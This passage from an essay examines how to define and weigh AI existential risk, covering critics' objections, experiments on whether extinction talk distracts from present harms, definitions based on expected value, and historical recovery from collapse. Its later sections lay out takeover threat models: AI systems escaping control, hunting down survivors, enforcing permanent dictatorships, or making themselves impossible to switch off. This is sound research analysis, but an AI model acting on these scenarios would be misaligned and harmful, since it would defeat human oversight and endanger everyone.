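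None of this puts discrimination or disinformation ahead of extinction. Cremer and Kemp call the study of extinction commendable and overdue, and they assume most people would agree that extinction should be avoided. Their objection to the definition is strongest for outcomes people survive, such as permanent stagnation, and weakest for extinction. They propose separating the study of what could kill everyone from the ethics of what humanity should become. They also want citizens' assemblies to debate proposed policies, which ordinary people would then have to approve. They expect citizens to be more cautious than their governments, so this process might lead to stricter limits on AI development.

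The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper by Gebru's own institute, DAIR, the ideals behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a person's, have roots in Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that the movement to build AGI still contains much of the racism, ableism and other prejudice that drove the eugenicists. In their view, it produces systems that harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability. They recommend building systems with a well-defined scope instead, according to Jaiswal (2025), a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

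The obvious reply is that whether AI systems can escape human control doesn't depend on what the first people to worry about it thought about eugenics. The case for worrying about existential risk also doesn't need techno-utopian premises, since Shulman and Thornley's argument relies only on the interests of living citizens. And the acronym covers people who disagree about the most important practical question, whether to build AGI as fast as possible or stop anyone from building it. Torres writes that effective altruists and the "effective accelerationists" who want faster progress have "more or less identical" visions of the future. But two groups can hope for the same distant future and still disagree about whether humanity should take the risk of building AGI now.

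A company that sells AI while warning that it could cause extinction may be using the warnings to look responsible. Outsiders can check this charge about accountability by comparing the company's statements with its conduct, without relying on history.

Critics who stay out of the debate also make it narrower. Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that the political left has largely refused to engage seriously with what AI could become and has left the subject to the right. He quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI as saying that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-range future. If too narrow a group decides what counts as an existential risk, one remedy is for more kinds of people to study it.

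A related complaint concerns rich and poor countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes earlier work by one of its authors, which accuses wealthy parties in the global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". The paper mentions Kenya, where misinformation campaigns were doing damage before today's language models existed. Without dismissing existential risk, it questions whether that risk should come first and whose lives people have in mind when they rank the dangers.

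### Recoverable for whom?

Suppose face-recognition software wrongly matches a man to a robbery, and he spends eight years in prison before a court clears him. The state pays compensation, the police stop using the software, and a new law prevents similar mistakes. Society has recovered from the error, but the man has permanently lost eight years of his life, and perhaps his marriage and career.

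Bostrom's grid includes such personal losses, so people with different views on existential risk can agree on what happened to the man. They disagree about whose recovery should matter most to a government deciding what to prevent.

Averages can hide some people's losses. Suppose everyone in a country starts with the same income. After AI disrupts the economy, nine people in ten earn 2% more than before, and the tenth earns 18% less. Average income is unchanged, so an economist could report a full recovery. If the same tenth of the population also bears the losses in later crises, average income can recover each time while those people become steadily poorer.

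De Backer (2026), in *Resilience without limits*, makes a similar point about the European Union's campaign to prepare households for emergencies. He argues that the word "resilience" lets a society talk about loss "without having to say what it will lose". Anyone planning for a resilient society, including Kapoor and colleagues, should say whose losses they would accept.

A harm that a country recovers from can still be permanent for its victims, so a government can't justify neglecting it just by showing that the country would recover. But this argument does not put recoverable harms first, because extinction would also happen to individuals. If a wrongful conviction is so bad because one person's loss is permanent, the same reasoning applies to eight billion deaths. Anyone who compares dangers by counting individual victims still has to ask how likely each danger is.

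A better version of the argument appeals to what people are owed. The man in prison has a claim against the state that put him there. The state can't answer it by saying that the money for his appeal would do more good as a grant for AI safety research. Courts don't accept that kind of reasoning, and few people would want them to. Workers whom an employer's software unlawfully rejects could be said to have a similar claim. These claims limit what a government may sacrifice for the future.

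However, much of what governments do lies within those limits. A legislature that has met its obligations to victims still has to divide research money, inspectors and its own time among dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. People can also have a claim against companies that expose them to a risk of death without their consent. If advanced AI might kill everyone, a few companies are imposing that risk on the whole world, and the argument from justice becomes a reason to restrain them.

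### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many critics add that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Britain's House of Lords has said that apocalyptic fears about AI are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it accepted that catastrophes could not be ruled out. Calling existential risk a distraction presupposes that it matters less. But these critics are also making a factual claim, that hearing about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms.

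*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the causal steps in the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In one version of the claim, the talk makes AI seem powerful, which attracts hype and investment, and the hype distracts from those harms. The paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the interest and investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did increase investment, that alone would not show that investment reduced attention to present harms. The paper does accept that technology executives could distract from those harms when they oppose regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

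The best direct evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May one 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June one 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced for gender and ideology. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them after seeing the results.

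Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, one group only about existential threats from AI, another only about immediate harms, and the third only about benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. Not every experiment included all of these questions.

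The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed the ratings. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05, adjusted for the number of comparisons, as a sign that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
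| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell. In May, participants who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger June experiment did not replicate this drop. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of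 roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, which is consistent with a small drop but not one as large as May's.

In June, participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two harms about equally. This is surprising because existential harm includes human extinction, and it suggests that many participants did not think about impact the way Parfit did.

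*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes makes a more cautious claim in a University of Zurich news release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Her caution is justified, because the experiments tested only part of the claim. A person can rate both dangers 9 out of 10, but a newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has to leave another story off it. The experiments didn't test this displacement, because the control group read no headlines that the existential ones could have replaced. Participants also answered after a single sitting, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage.

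Warnings about extinction also do not seem to move people very much, which is another reason to doubt that they are crowding out other worries. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilization. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of the researchers work for organizations that want to mobilize the public, which gives them a practical interest in the answer but also a reason to get it right.

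### Money and laws

Surveys of the public reveal little about how foundations award grants or how legislators spend their time. A few program officers or committee chairs could shift their priorities without any change in public opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction among individuals but leaves open whether distraction affects institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

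The evidence from the months after the extinction statement of May 2023 is ambiguous. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. Britain's summit at Bletchley Park the following month focused on the extreme dangers, and its organizers said that other international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. Neither event shows what governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. The executive order might have been stronger on discrimination, or it might not have been issued.

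A real test would need a comparison, such as whether funders who began to support work on existential risk cut their grants for work on bias more than similar funders who did not. Researchers could also compare how many bills on present harms passed in legislatures that debated extinction and in those that didn't. Even then, they would have to allow for the possibility that powerful new models caused both kinds of concern.

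Experts have not converged on a single danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three risks, from a list of 24, that most concerned them for the period from 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by the centralization of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, about half the leading share. The five-year limit probably favored nearer dangers. The top three risks do not belong clearly to either side of the argument, because each is a present problem that could also contribute to a permanent loss.

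## Whether permanent loss can be told apart from slow recovery

People who hold the four views often mean different things by "recoverable". Suppose AI-written news drives every newspaper in a country out of business, and people need 50 years to build a press they can trust again. By Bostrom's and Ord's standard, this loss is recoverable, because humanity's long-term prospects survive it. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* could still class it as an irreversible change, since that category includes damage that may only be difficult to reverse. On Kasirzadeh's account, much would depend on whether another shock arrived during the 50 years, while society was less able to withstand it. A critic who puts present harms first could point to the people who died in those years without ever getting reliable news again.

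People who agreed on what has to recover would still have to decide how unlikely recovery must be before they call a loss permanent.

### A regime that people might escape

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) uses two imaginary dictatorships to examine this problem. In one, a totalitarian regime takes over Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, leaving no chance of escape. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone dies. The takeover did most of the damage, because after it humanity was bound to die out sooner or later. Yet if only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, the catastrophe is the eruption. Bostrom's definition gives the better answer here because it counts the takeover, which permanently destroyed humanity's potential.

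In the other case, humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime. This takeover still seems to count as an existential catastrophe, because people have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent the first one. But if it counts and humanity later escapes and recovers, the loss was not permanent after all. Bostrom's definition doesn't clearly settle whether it counts. Cotton-Barratt and Ord trace the difficulty to treating humanity's potential as either intact or lost, when a regime like this reduces it without eliminating it.

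They therefore propose that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". To find the expected value of the future, one multiplies the value of each possible future by its probability and adds the results. Let V be the value of a free future, and p the chance of escape. Assume that a free future was certain before the takeover, that life under the regime is worth nothing, and that escape restores everything. Then

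expected value after the takeover = p × V + (1 − p) × 0 = pV

fraction lost = (V − pV)/V = 1 − p

A 10% chance of escape means losing 90% of expected value, and a 90% chance means losing 10%. Greaves suggests a "large fraction" might be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable.

| Chance of escape | Expected value lost | Existential catastrophe if the line is 50%? | If the line is 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
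| 1% | 99% | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 90% | Yes | Exactly on the line |
| 40% | 60% | Yes | No |
| 60% | 40% | No | No |
| 90% | 10% | No | No |

The dictator, the cameras and the prisons could be the same in every row. Greaves accepts that any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary and thinks this is appropriate because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague.

Life under a real dictatorship usually has some value for at least some people. If it has a fraction w of the value of a free future, and p is the chance of escape, the expected loss becomes (1 − p)(1 − w). With a 40% chance of escape and life half as good, the loss is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, which is below both cut-offs.

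The new definition also allows more than one existential catastrophe. If people start with a 10% chance of escape and later lose it, the takeover costs them 90% of the original expected value and the later event costs them everything that remained. If they escape instead, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the escape an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value. (J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.)

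The new definition solves the puzzle, but it means an existential catastrophe no longer has to be permanent. Bostrom assumed that nobody gets a second chance when he argued that humanity can't learn about such disasters by trial and error, but under the new definition some people do get one.

### Before or after the fact

How to classify a borderline case depends on further choices, which Greaves sets out in her survey of definitions. One hypothetical case is a world dictatorship that rules through AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Life under it has no value, and the best evidence its subjects have implies a 10% chance that anyone will ever overthrow it.

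One option is to judge the takeover after the fact, by the value that humanity actually loses. People living under the regime then can't be sure whether an existential catastrophe has happened, although they should think it 90% likely. If a rebellion succeeds a century later, the takeover was never an existential catastrophe. Greaves considers this reasonable, but it has a strange consequence for ordinary acts. Helping a stranger across the road can affect who is born, and the help counts as an existential catastrophe if one of those people sets up a permanent dictatorship.

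Judging the takeover by its expected value at the time avoids most of this, since nobody could have foreseen where the help would lead. The takeover then counts as an existential catastrophe even if the rebellion succeeds.

Another option is to ask how much potential humanity has lost. If "potential" means the best future that is still possible, the takeover doesn't reduce it, because people might still escape. Greaves points out that even extinction might not reduce potential in this sense, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together atom by atom. Potential could instead mean the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. But in many of the scenarios people fear, they don't expect humanity to act well, and this definition assumes that it will. Because of these problems, Greaves equates losing potential with losing expected value.

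### Whose probabilities?

Anyone who uses expected value has to specify what evidence the probabilities are based on. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that cannot be overthrown because of its AI, though only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else reasonably hopes for a successful rebellion. If the chance of escape is 90% based on the public's evidence, the takeover reduces expected value by 10% on that evidence and by 100% on the inner circle's evidence.

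Suppose someone leaks the secret that the regime is permanent. The leak only reveals an existential catastrophe, though it might seem to be one because the public's estimate of the future collapses. Greaves prefers to ask what the leak would cause. It would not cause the regime to become permanent, so it is not a catastrophe.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind, which don't depend on anyone's evidence. On this view, the chance of escape was zero from the moment the regime became unbreakable. But if the laws of physics fix everything that happens, the actual future always has a 100% chance, and no event changes that. The relevant chances would have to come from a higher-level theory, such as one about how governments fall, and it is unclear which one. For this reason, Greaves leans toward probabilities based on evidence, but doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

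The table applies each definition to the AI dictatorship with an apparent 10% chance of escape, using the 50% cut-off where one is needed.

| What makes something an existential catastrophe | Is the takeover one? | What if people later escape? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | Still no |
| Loss of actual value | Probably | It never was one |
| Loss of the best possible future | No | Still no |
| Loss of expected value, on the public's evidence | Yes | It still was one |
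| Loss of expected value, by objective chances | Depends on the true chance of escape, which may be unknown | Same answer as before |

Because of these differences, two forecasters could agree about everything that might happen and still publish different numbers. Suppose both think there is a 20% chance that such a regime will arise. If the chance of escape is 60%, the chance of a permanent loss is 20% × 40%, or 8%. But the takeover would reduce expected value by less than half, so a forecaster using the 50% cut-off should report no existential risk from it. If the chance of escape is only 30%, the chance of a permanent loss is 14%, but the forecaster using the cut-off should report 20%.

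The dispute matters little when deciding how much to spend on preventing the regime, because a 90% chance of losing everything and a certain loss of 90% of expected value amount to the same expected loss.

Past expectations affect the verdict too. If people were already 99% sure that the dictatorship was coming, and a free future is worth 100 units, then before the takeover they expected

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9 units

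Suppose a pessimist already thinks an AI takeover is almost certain. If the takeover then lowers their estimate of the future's expected value from about 10.9 to 10, it reduces expected value by only 8%. Greaves notes that an almost certain event is close to being the status quo. A pessimist who thinks a takeover is now unavoidable would therefore have to say that the existential catastrophe happened earlier, when people lost their last good chance to prevent it.

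Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as the *permanent* loss of a large fraction of expected value. She restores the permanence requirement to exclude cases such as her example of a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all, after which life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as the loss from extinction, but the harm would be over by 2200.

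### Low odds of recovery

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist on separating outcomes from their probabilities. In their view, a low estimated chance of recovery doesn't show that a collapse is irreversible, just as a low estimated chance of survival is not extinction. A failure to recover by some date also doesn't prove that recovery will never happen. A researcher who has measured 50 years without recovery should report only that. To call the loss permanent, the researcher must also explain why every realistic means of recovery would remain unavailable.

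*Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) explains that Bostrom's later grid describes existential risks as affecting every generation that could ever exist. Nobody can wait to observe that, so the evidence has to concern whatever keeps people from recovering, such as weapons that need no soldiers. This standard is demanding, but it is hard to see a substitute.

The essay *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, defines lock-in as a state that civilization is extremely unlikely ever to leave. It gives the example of a dictator who can hold power for only ten years, but uses that time to find a way to rule for 20 more. During those 20 years, the regime develops AGI and uses it to stay in power indefinitely. An observer in the fifth year might reasonably have called the dictatorship temporary. A harm that is recoverable at first can become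 permanent if people don't recover from it in time.

Loss of control over AI raises the same problem. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found that definitions differ on whether people can regain control. The definition in the EU's code of practice can cover a temporary loss, but the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* refers to AI systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". It is unclear whether that phrase includes cases where regaining control would be possible but extremely costly.

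Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of severity for loss of control. A "deviation" is easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. They rate scenarios partly by persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt. They compare interrupting it to stopping a line of dominoes halfway, which leaves the fallen ones down. If an AI agent erases the only copy of a national archive and an engineer easily shuts the agent down a minute later, the archive is still permanently lost.

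Their chart can't show a permanent harm with a low economic cost. They used the same estimate of economic cost for severity and persistence, so such a harm would look mild on both. They also found no numerical threshold for existential catastrophe in the literature and drew their own for illustration. Of the 12 scenarios concrete enough to plot, the four in the strict category all end in human extinction. They left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain, which removed the cases that are hardest to classify.

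### Recovery to what, and by when?

In *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, the forum writer Arepo (2022) complains that people use "recovery" from a collapse to mean anything from regaining industry to regaining today's technology or a space program capable of settling other worlds. Suppose the survivors of a collapse have a 90% chance of rebuilding industry, a 70% chance of regaining today's technology if they do, and a 50% chance of settling space from there.

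| Standard for recovery | Chance of meeting it |
|---|---|
| Industry | 90% |
| Today's technology | 90% × 70% = 63% |
| Settling space | 63% × 50% = about 32% |

The collapse is probably recoverable by the first two standards but probably permanent by the third. Even "today's technology" is unclear, because a rebuilding society might invent things in a different order. Arepo cites the writer Lewis Dartnell, who imagines old-fashioned windmills feeding electricity into local grids.

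Sienicki and Sienicki set a looser standard, under which society can recover without restoring present institutions, as long as people regain enough capacity for a viable future. Similarly, people can recover from disempowerment without supervising every machine, but they need practical ways to challenge decisions and change the rules. Sienicki and Sienicki put human influence on a scale from 0 to 1 but set no threshold for recovery and don't specify how that influence is distributed. It is therefore unclear whether humanity would have recovered if only a few hundred owners of AI companies regained control from their machines.

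Whether a society has recovered can depend on whether it is compared with its past or with where it would have been without the harm. If an AI-driven crisis shrinks an economy by 20% and it takes ten years to return to its old size, it has recovered compared with its past. But if it would otherwise have grown by 2% a year, it is still 18% smaller than it would have been.

The time allowed for recovery matters just as much. A dictatorship that lasts 1,000 years covers about 40 generations. Someone who cares mainly about the next million years could still call it recoverable, while a government planning for the next century would reasonably treat it as permanent. A claim that a harm is recoverable is therefore unclear unless it specifies what counts as recovery and by when.

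### Do possible futures fall into two groups?

The line between permanent loss and slow recovery would be fairly sharp in practice if nearly all likely futures were either very good or close to worthless. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful to the extent that this is true. He also mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilizations would eventually approach the best possible path. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this to gravity, since most objects near a planet either fall in or fly away.

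The essay then argues against the comparison. A dictator with secure power could make the world wonderful, terrible or anything in between, depending on what he wanted. He might learn what is morally best and not care. Groups with different values might also divide up space, and the future could then have any fraction of its possible value. These examples show that middling futures are possible, not that they are likely, and the essay admits deep uncertainty. But that uncertainty is a reason not to assume that there are only two groups of futures.

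A loss can also be permanent without being drastic. In one of the essay's examples, a world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make the future 5% less valuable forever. Expected value would be 95% of what it could be with the government and 99% without it. The permanent loss therefore lowers expected value more than the extinction risk does, though it falls far short of either cut-off for an existential catastrophe.

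Arepo argues that there is little reason to separate recoverable from unrecoverable states. He suggests that even a setback like the 2008 financial crisis slightly raises the chance that humanity dies out early. On this view, every disaster has some chance of leading to permanent loss, and the useful task is to estimate that chance.

### Where the line is sharp

Extinction is different because it does not come in degrees. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call it a "natural division" and recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what people mean. However, a group of survivors too small to reproduce is not yet extinct, as Sienicki and Sienicki note. Greaves would not necessarily count it as a catastrophe if humans gave way to AI systems that were as intelligent and as capable of well-being, but that concerns how bad the end of the human species would be, not whether it had happened.

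Without extinction, permanent loss and slow recovery differ in degree. Arepo compares such differences to the one between mountains and hills, which he thinks doesn't justify separate categories. Yet people can tell Everest from a hill without agreeing on where hills end and mountains begin. Similarly, a regime with a 1% chance of escape destroys 99 times as much expected value as one with a 99% chance. Even if the 1% estimate is ten times too low, the expected loss is still 90%, against 1% for the other regime. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an online discussion of Bostrom's rule, similarly argues that the rule may be a valuable rule of thumb even if it is false as a strict principle.

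The label "irreversible" is least informative when the odds of recovery are near the middle, where a small change in them can change whether the label applies. If an analyst thinks an AI-backed dictatorship has a 30% chance of falling within a century and a 50% chance of ever falling, giving both figures tells people more than calling it irreversible.

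## Whether societies recover, and how likely permanent loss is

History is a limited guide to the odds of recovering from a disaster involving AI. Humanity has recovered from every disaster so far, including a plague that may have killed more than half of Europe's population, but people could rebuild because the plagues and wars ended and humans were still in charge. A disaster involving AI might not end, and humans might no longer be in charge.

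### The historical record

Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives estimated death tolls for four of the worst disasters on record.

| Disaster | Deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1350 | 75–200 million | 17–45% |
| First World War | 15–65 million | 1–4% |
| 1918 influenza | 50–100 million | 3–5% |
| Second World War | 40–85 million | 2–4% |

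Other estimates of the Black Death's toll are lower, at about a tenth of the world's population. Europe lost 30 to 60% of its people by Beckstead's figures, and its population took roughly two centuries to recover. Recovery from the world wars was much faster. Western Europe's economy was larger in 1950 than before the Second World War. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima and damaged some 90% of the buildings, but a few trains were running within days, and the city's population recovered within ten years.

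Some older collapses lasted far longer. The city of Rome declined in the fifth century and did not regain its ancient peak population until the 1930s. The Hittite empire fell around 1200 BC and never came back, though other states eventually flourished in the same region.

*How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) describes work by Riris and colleagues, who combined radiocarbon dates from 16 studies to track populations over the past 30,000 years. More dated material from a period suggests that more people were alive then. Every region had repeated declines. Most populations took 100 to 500 years to recover, and the longest decline lasted 2,000 years. Societies that had been through more declines tended to recover faster, which is a little worrying because modern civilization has been through almost none.

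How much should this record reassure anyone? Four recoveries out of four sounds good, but the sample is tiny. If each of Beckstead's disasters had independently had a 50% chance of doing permanent damage, the chance of four recoveries in a row would have been

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = about 6%

That is unlikely but not absurd. Most people think the true odds of permanent damage were much lower than 50%, and they base this on knowledge of how societies work rather than on the count.

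The cases are also poor matches for the disasters people now worry about. The three modern ones killed about 5% of humanity or less. The Black Death killed a larger share, but it came before the rapid growth of science and industry, so there was less to disrupt. Beckstead compares humanity to an inexperienced gardener who can't be sure that a sapling will still grow into a redwood after losing 40% of its branches.

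Another problem is that only survivors can look back. Imagine 1,000 planets, each with a species like ours, and suppose that 900 of the species die out. Historians on the other 100 planets will all find that their own species has survived everything so far, and they would find the same if only one species in the thousand had died out. So humanity's survival is weak evidence about how close it came to extinction. The problem is less serious for smaller disasters, because people would have been around to record a failure to recover, and they did record some, such as the Hittites'.

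### Would survivors rebuild?

In 2020, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered three cases to study how many people a catastrophe would have to kill before the collapse of civilization killed the rest.

| Initial deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
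| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Her best guess was that the population would have to fall to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 before extinction became more likely than survival. Survivors could live for a year or more on food already in shops and warehouses while they learned to farm. One to two billion people are subsistence farmers, and many of them would already know how to feed themselves.

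Rodriguez's main argument is that survivors would be scattered, so that a drought or an epidemic that wiped out one group would miss most of the others. If each of n groups has a chance q of dying out, and their fates are independent, then

chance of extinction = qⁿ

If eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out (a very pessimistic value of q), the chance that every group dies out is only about 1 in 3,000. That chance rises to 45% with 80 groups of 100,000, and to 92% with eight groups of a million. But Rodriguez finds it hard to believe that a group of 100,000 people would have a 99% chance of dying out, let alone a group of a million. The calculation assumes that each group's survival is independent of the others', which she acknowledges is the weak point. If the same thing threatens every group at once, the chance of extinction could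 approach 99% however many groups there are.

There is less evidence on whether societies would rebuild after a catastrophe than on whether people would survive one. Jehn estimates that going from hunting and gathering to a modern economy would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. That includes about 2,000 years to establish farming, another 2,500 to reach a complex pre-industrial state, and 500 more to industrialize. Other guesses range from about a century to more than 30,000 years, mostly because people disagree about how much the survivors could salvage from books and machines.

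Even a 5,000-year recovery would be short compared with the about 200,000 years our species has existed. If natural disasters had a 1 in 200,000 chance of ending our species each year, the chance of extinction during that recovery would be about 2.5%. The greater danger is that survivors stop making progress before they have fully recovered.

Farming and complex states each began independently in several places, but the Industrial Revolution arguably happened only once, in Britain, and spread from there. Beckstead asked historians whether it was bound to happen. David Christian thought some very general features, such as the use of fossil fuels, were essentially inevitable once a species could pass on large amounts of knowledge. Joel Mokyr thought industry needed an unusual scientific culture, which could easily never have arisen.

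The philosopher William MacAskill thinks humanity would probably recover even if 99% of people died, since the remaining 80 million would be about as many as were alive in 2500 BC and would know far more. His main worry is that the first industrial societies dug up much of the coal that was easy to reach, so survivors might have to industrialize again without it. Metals may be easier to get than before, because people could melt down scrap from the ruins.

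Jehn is also cautious because a worldwide collapse would leave no industrialized countries to borrow technology from. China had such countries to borrow from when it cut the share of its workforce in farming from about 80% to 25% in only 50 years. This gives some support to the premise that societies recover largely with help from neighbors, which Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway depends on. Libraries and abandoned machines would replace some of that help. Jehn expects humanity to regain pre-industrial levels within a few thousand years if the environment is not too badly damaged, but is unsure about recovery beyond that.

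Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in the collection *How Worlds Collapse*, considers an unrecoverable collapse unlikely, though he doesn't rule it out. He thinks the more important question is which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world. In the same book, Luke Kemp argues that inequality and extractive hierarchy make societies fragile. If Kemp is right, survivors who restored the old hierarchy along with the old technology would leave their society vulnerable to another collapse.

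Beckstead guesses that full recovery from a disaster with hundreds of millions of deaths is much more likely than not. He still thinks such disasters threaten humanity's long-term prospects about as much as direct extinction does, because they are so much more probable. If they are 20 times as likely as extinction and humanity never recovers from 5% of them, the two dangers are equal. He thinks advanced AI may be an exception, because it might be about as likely to cause extinction as a lesser catastrophe.

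### Why AI might be different

A plague ends when it runs out of people it can infect, and the survivors then plant crops again. Conquerors, unlike plagues, have an interest in what happens afterward, but they have all been human, so rivals and death have limited their control. An AI system that took control might have both the ability and a reason to prevent recovery.

Luke Muehlhauser, whom Beckstead quotes, argued that people in well-stocked bunkers could outlast a nuclear war or an engineered virus, but that a superintelligent machine could seek out the humans it regarded as threats. Eight hundred scattered villages are good protection against drought but not against a machine that is searching for them, so the fates of the groups in Rodriguez's calculation would no longer be independent.

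A loss can also be permanent without anyone dying. Dictators grow old, their successors often want something different, and their soldiers may refuse orders. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman have argued that advanced AI could remove these weaknesses, and MacAskill has made a similar case. Software does not age, and a regime could store a detailed record of its goals in many places, compare the copies to correct errors, and leave enforcement to AI systems trained to pursue those goals. If the training worked, these systems would have no ambitions of their own and no relatives among the protesters they were ordered to suppress.

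It is very hard to make a regime permanent. Suppose that each year a dictatorship has a 2% chance of falling because its leader dies, a 2% chance of falling because its own forces turn on it, and a 1% chance of losing to a foreign rival. With a total risk of about 5% a year, it has about an even chance of falling within 14 years. If AI removes the first two risks, leaving only the 1% risk from foreign rivals, the regime has an even chance of lasting 69 years. That would be terrible for the people living under it, but it is about as long as the Soviet Union lasted. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the regime would have to reduce the total risk from all causes to less than one in a million per year.

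Besides loyal machines, lock-in therefore requires that the regime have no serious rivals, or a very stable truce with them, and that its leaders not fall out with one another. The regime would also have to make powerful AI systems reliably do what their owners want, a problem that worries AI safety researchers. If it failed, those systems might replace it as permanent ruler.

A society could also lose the ability to recover by coming to depend on automated institutions. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organization can keep the legal authority and physical means to switch off an AI system and still find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. In a hypothetical country, AI agents have run the power grid, the payment system and hospital supplies for 30 years. The engineers who once did this work have retired, and nobody has trained replacements. The government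 could still order a shutdown, but people would start dying within days.

After the Black Death, the surviving peasants still knew how to farm. Societies that depend on AI could lose that kind of knowledge long before any disaster, and their dependence might also make gradual disempowerment hard to reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki do not think this is inevitable, because a society can keep independent backup systems, retain people with the necessary skills and rehearse switching from automated to manual operation. They warn that seemingly separate backups may still fail together if they share communications or a power supply.

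### Permanent loss with and without a catastrophe

Because humanity could lose its future either through a disaster or without one, Sienicki and Sienicki split existential risk into two parts. Let C be the chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of a civilization, I the chance that such a catastrophe leads to permanent loss, and N the chance of permanent loss with no such catastrophe at all. Then

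existential risk = C × I + N

The formula follows from the rules of probability and doesn't depend on any theory about AI. It is useful mainly because people often forget N. Someone who considers only disasters and how well societies recover from them has assumed, without argument, that N is zero.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates, so the numbers here are only for illustration. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe, a 5% chance that it proves permanent, and a 1% chance of permanent loss without one:

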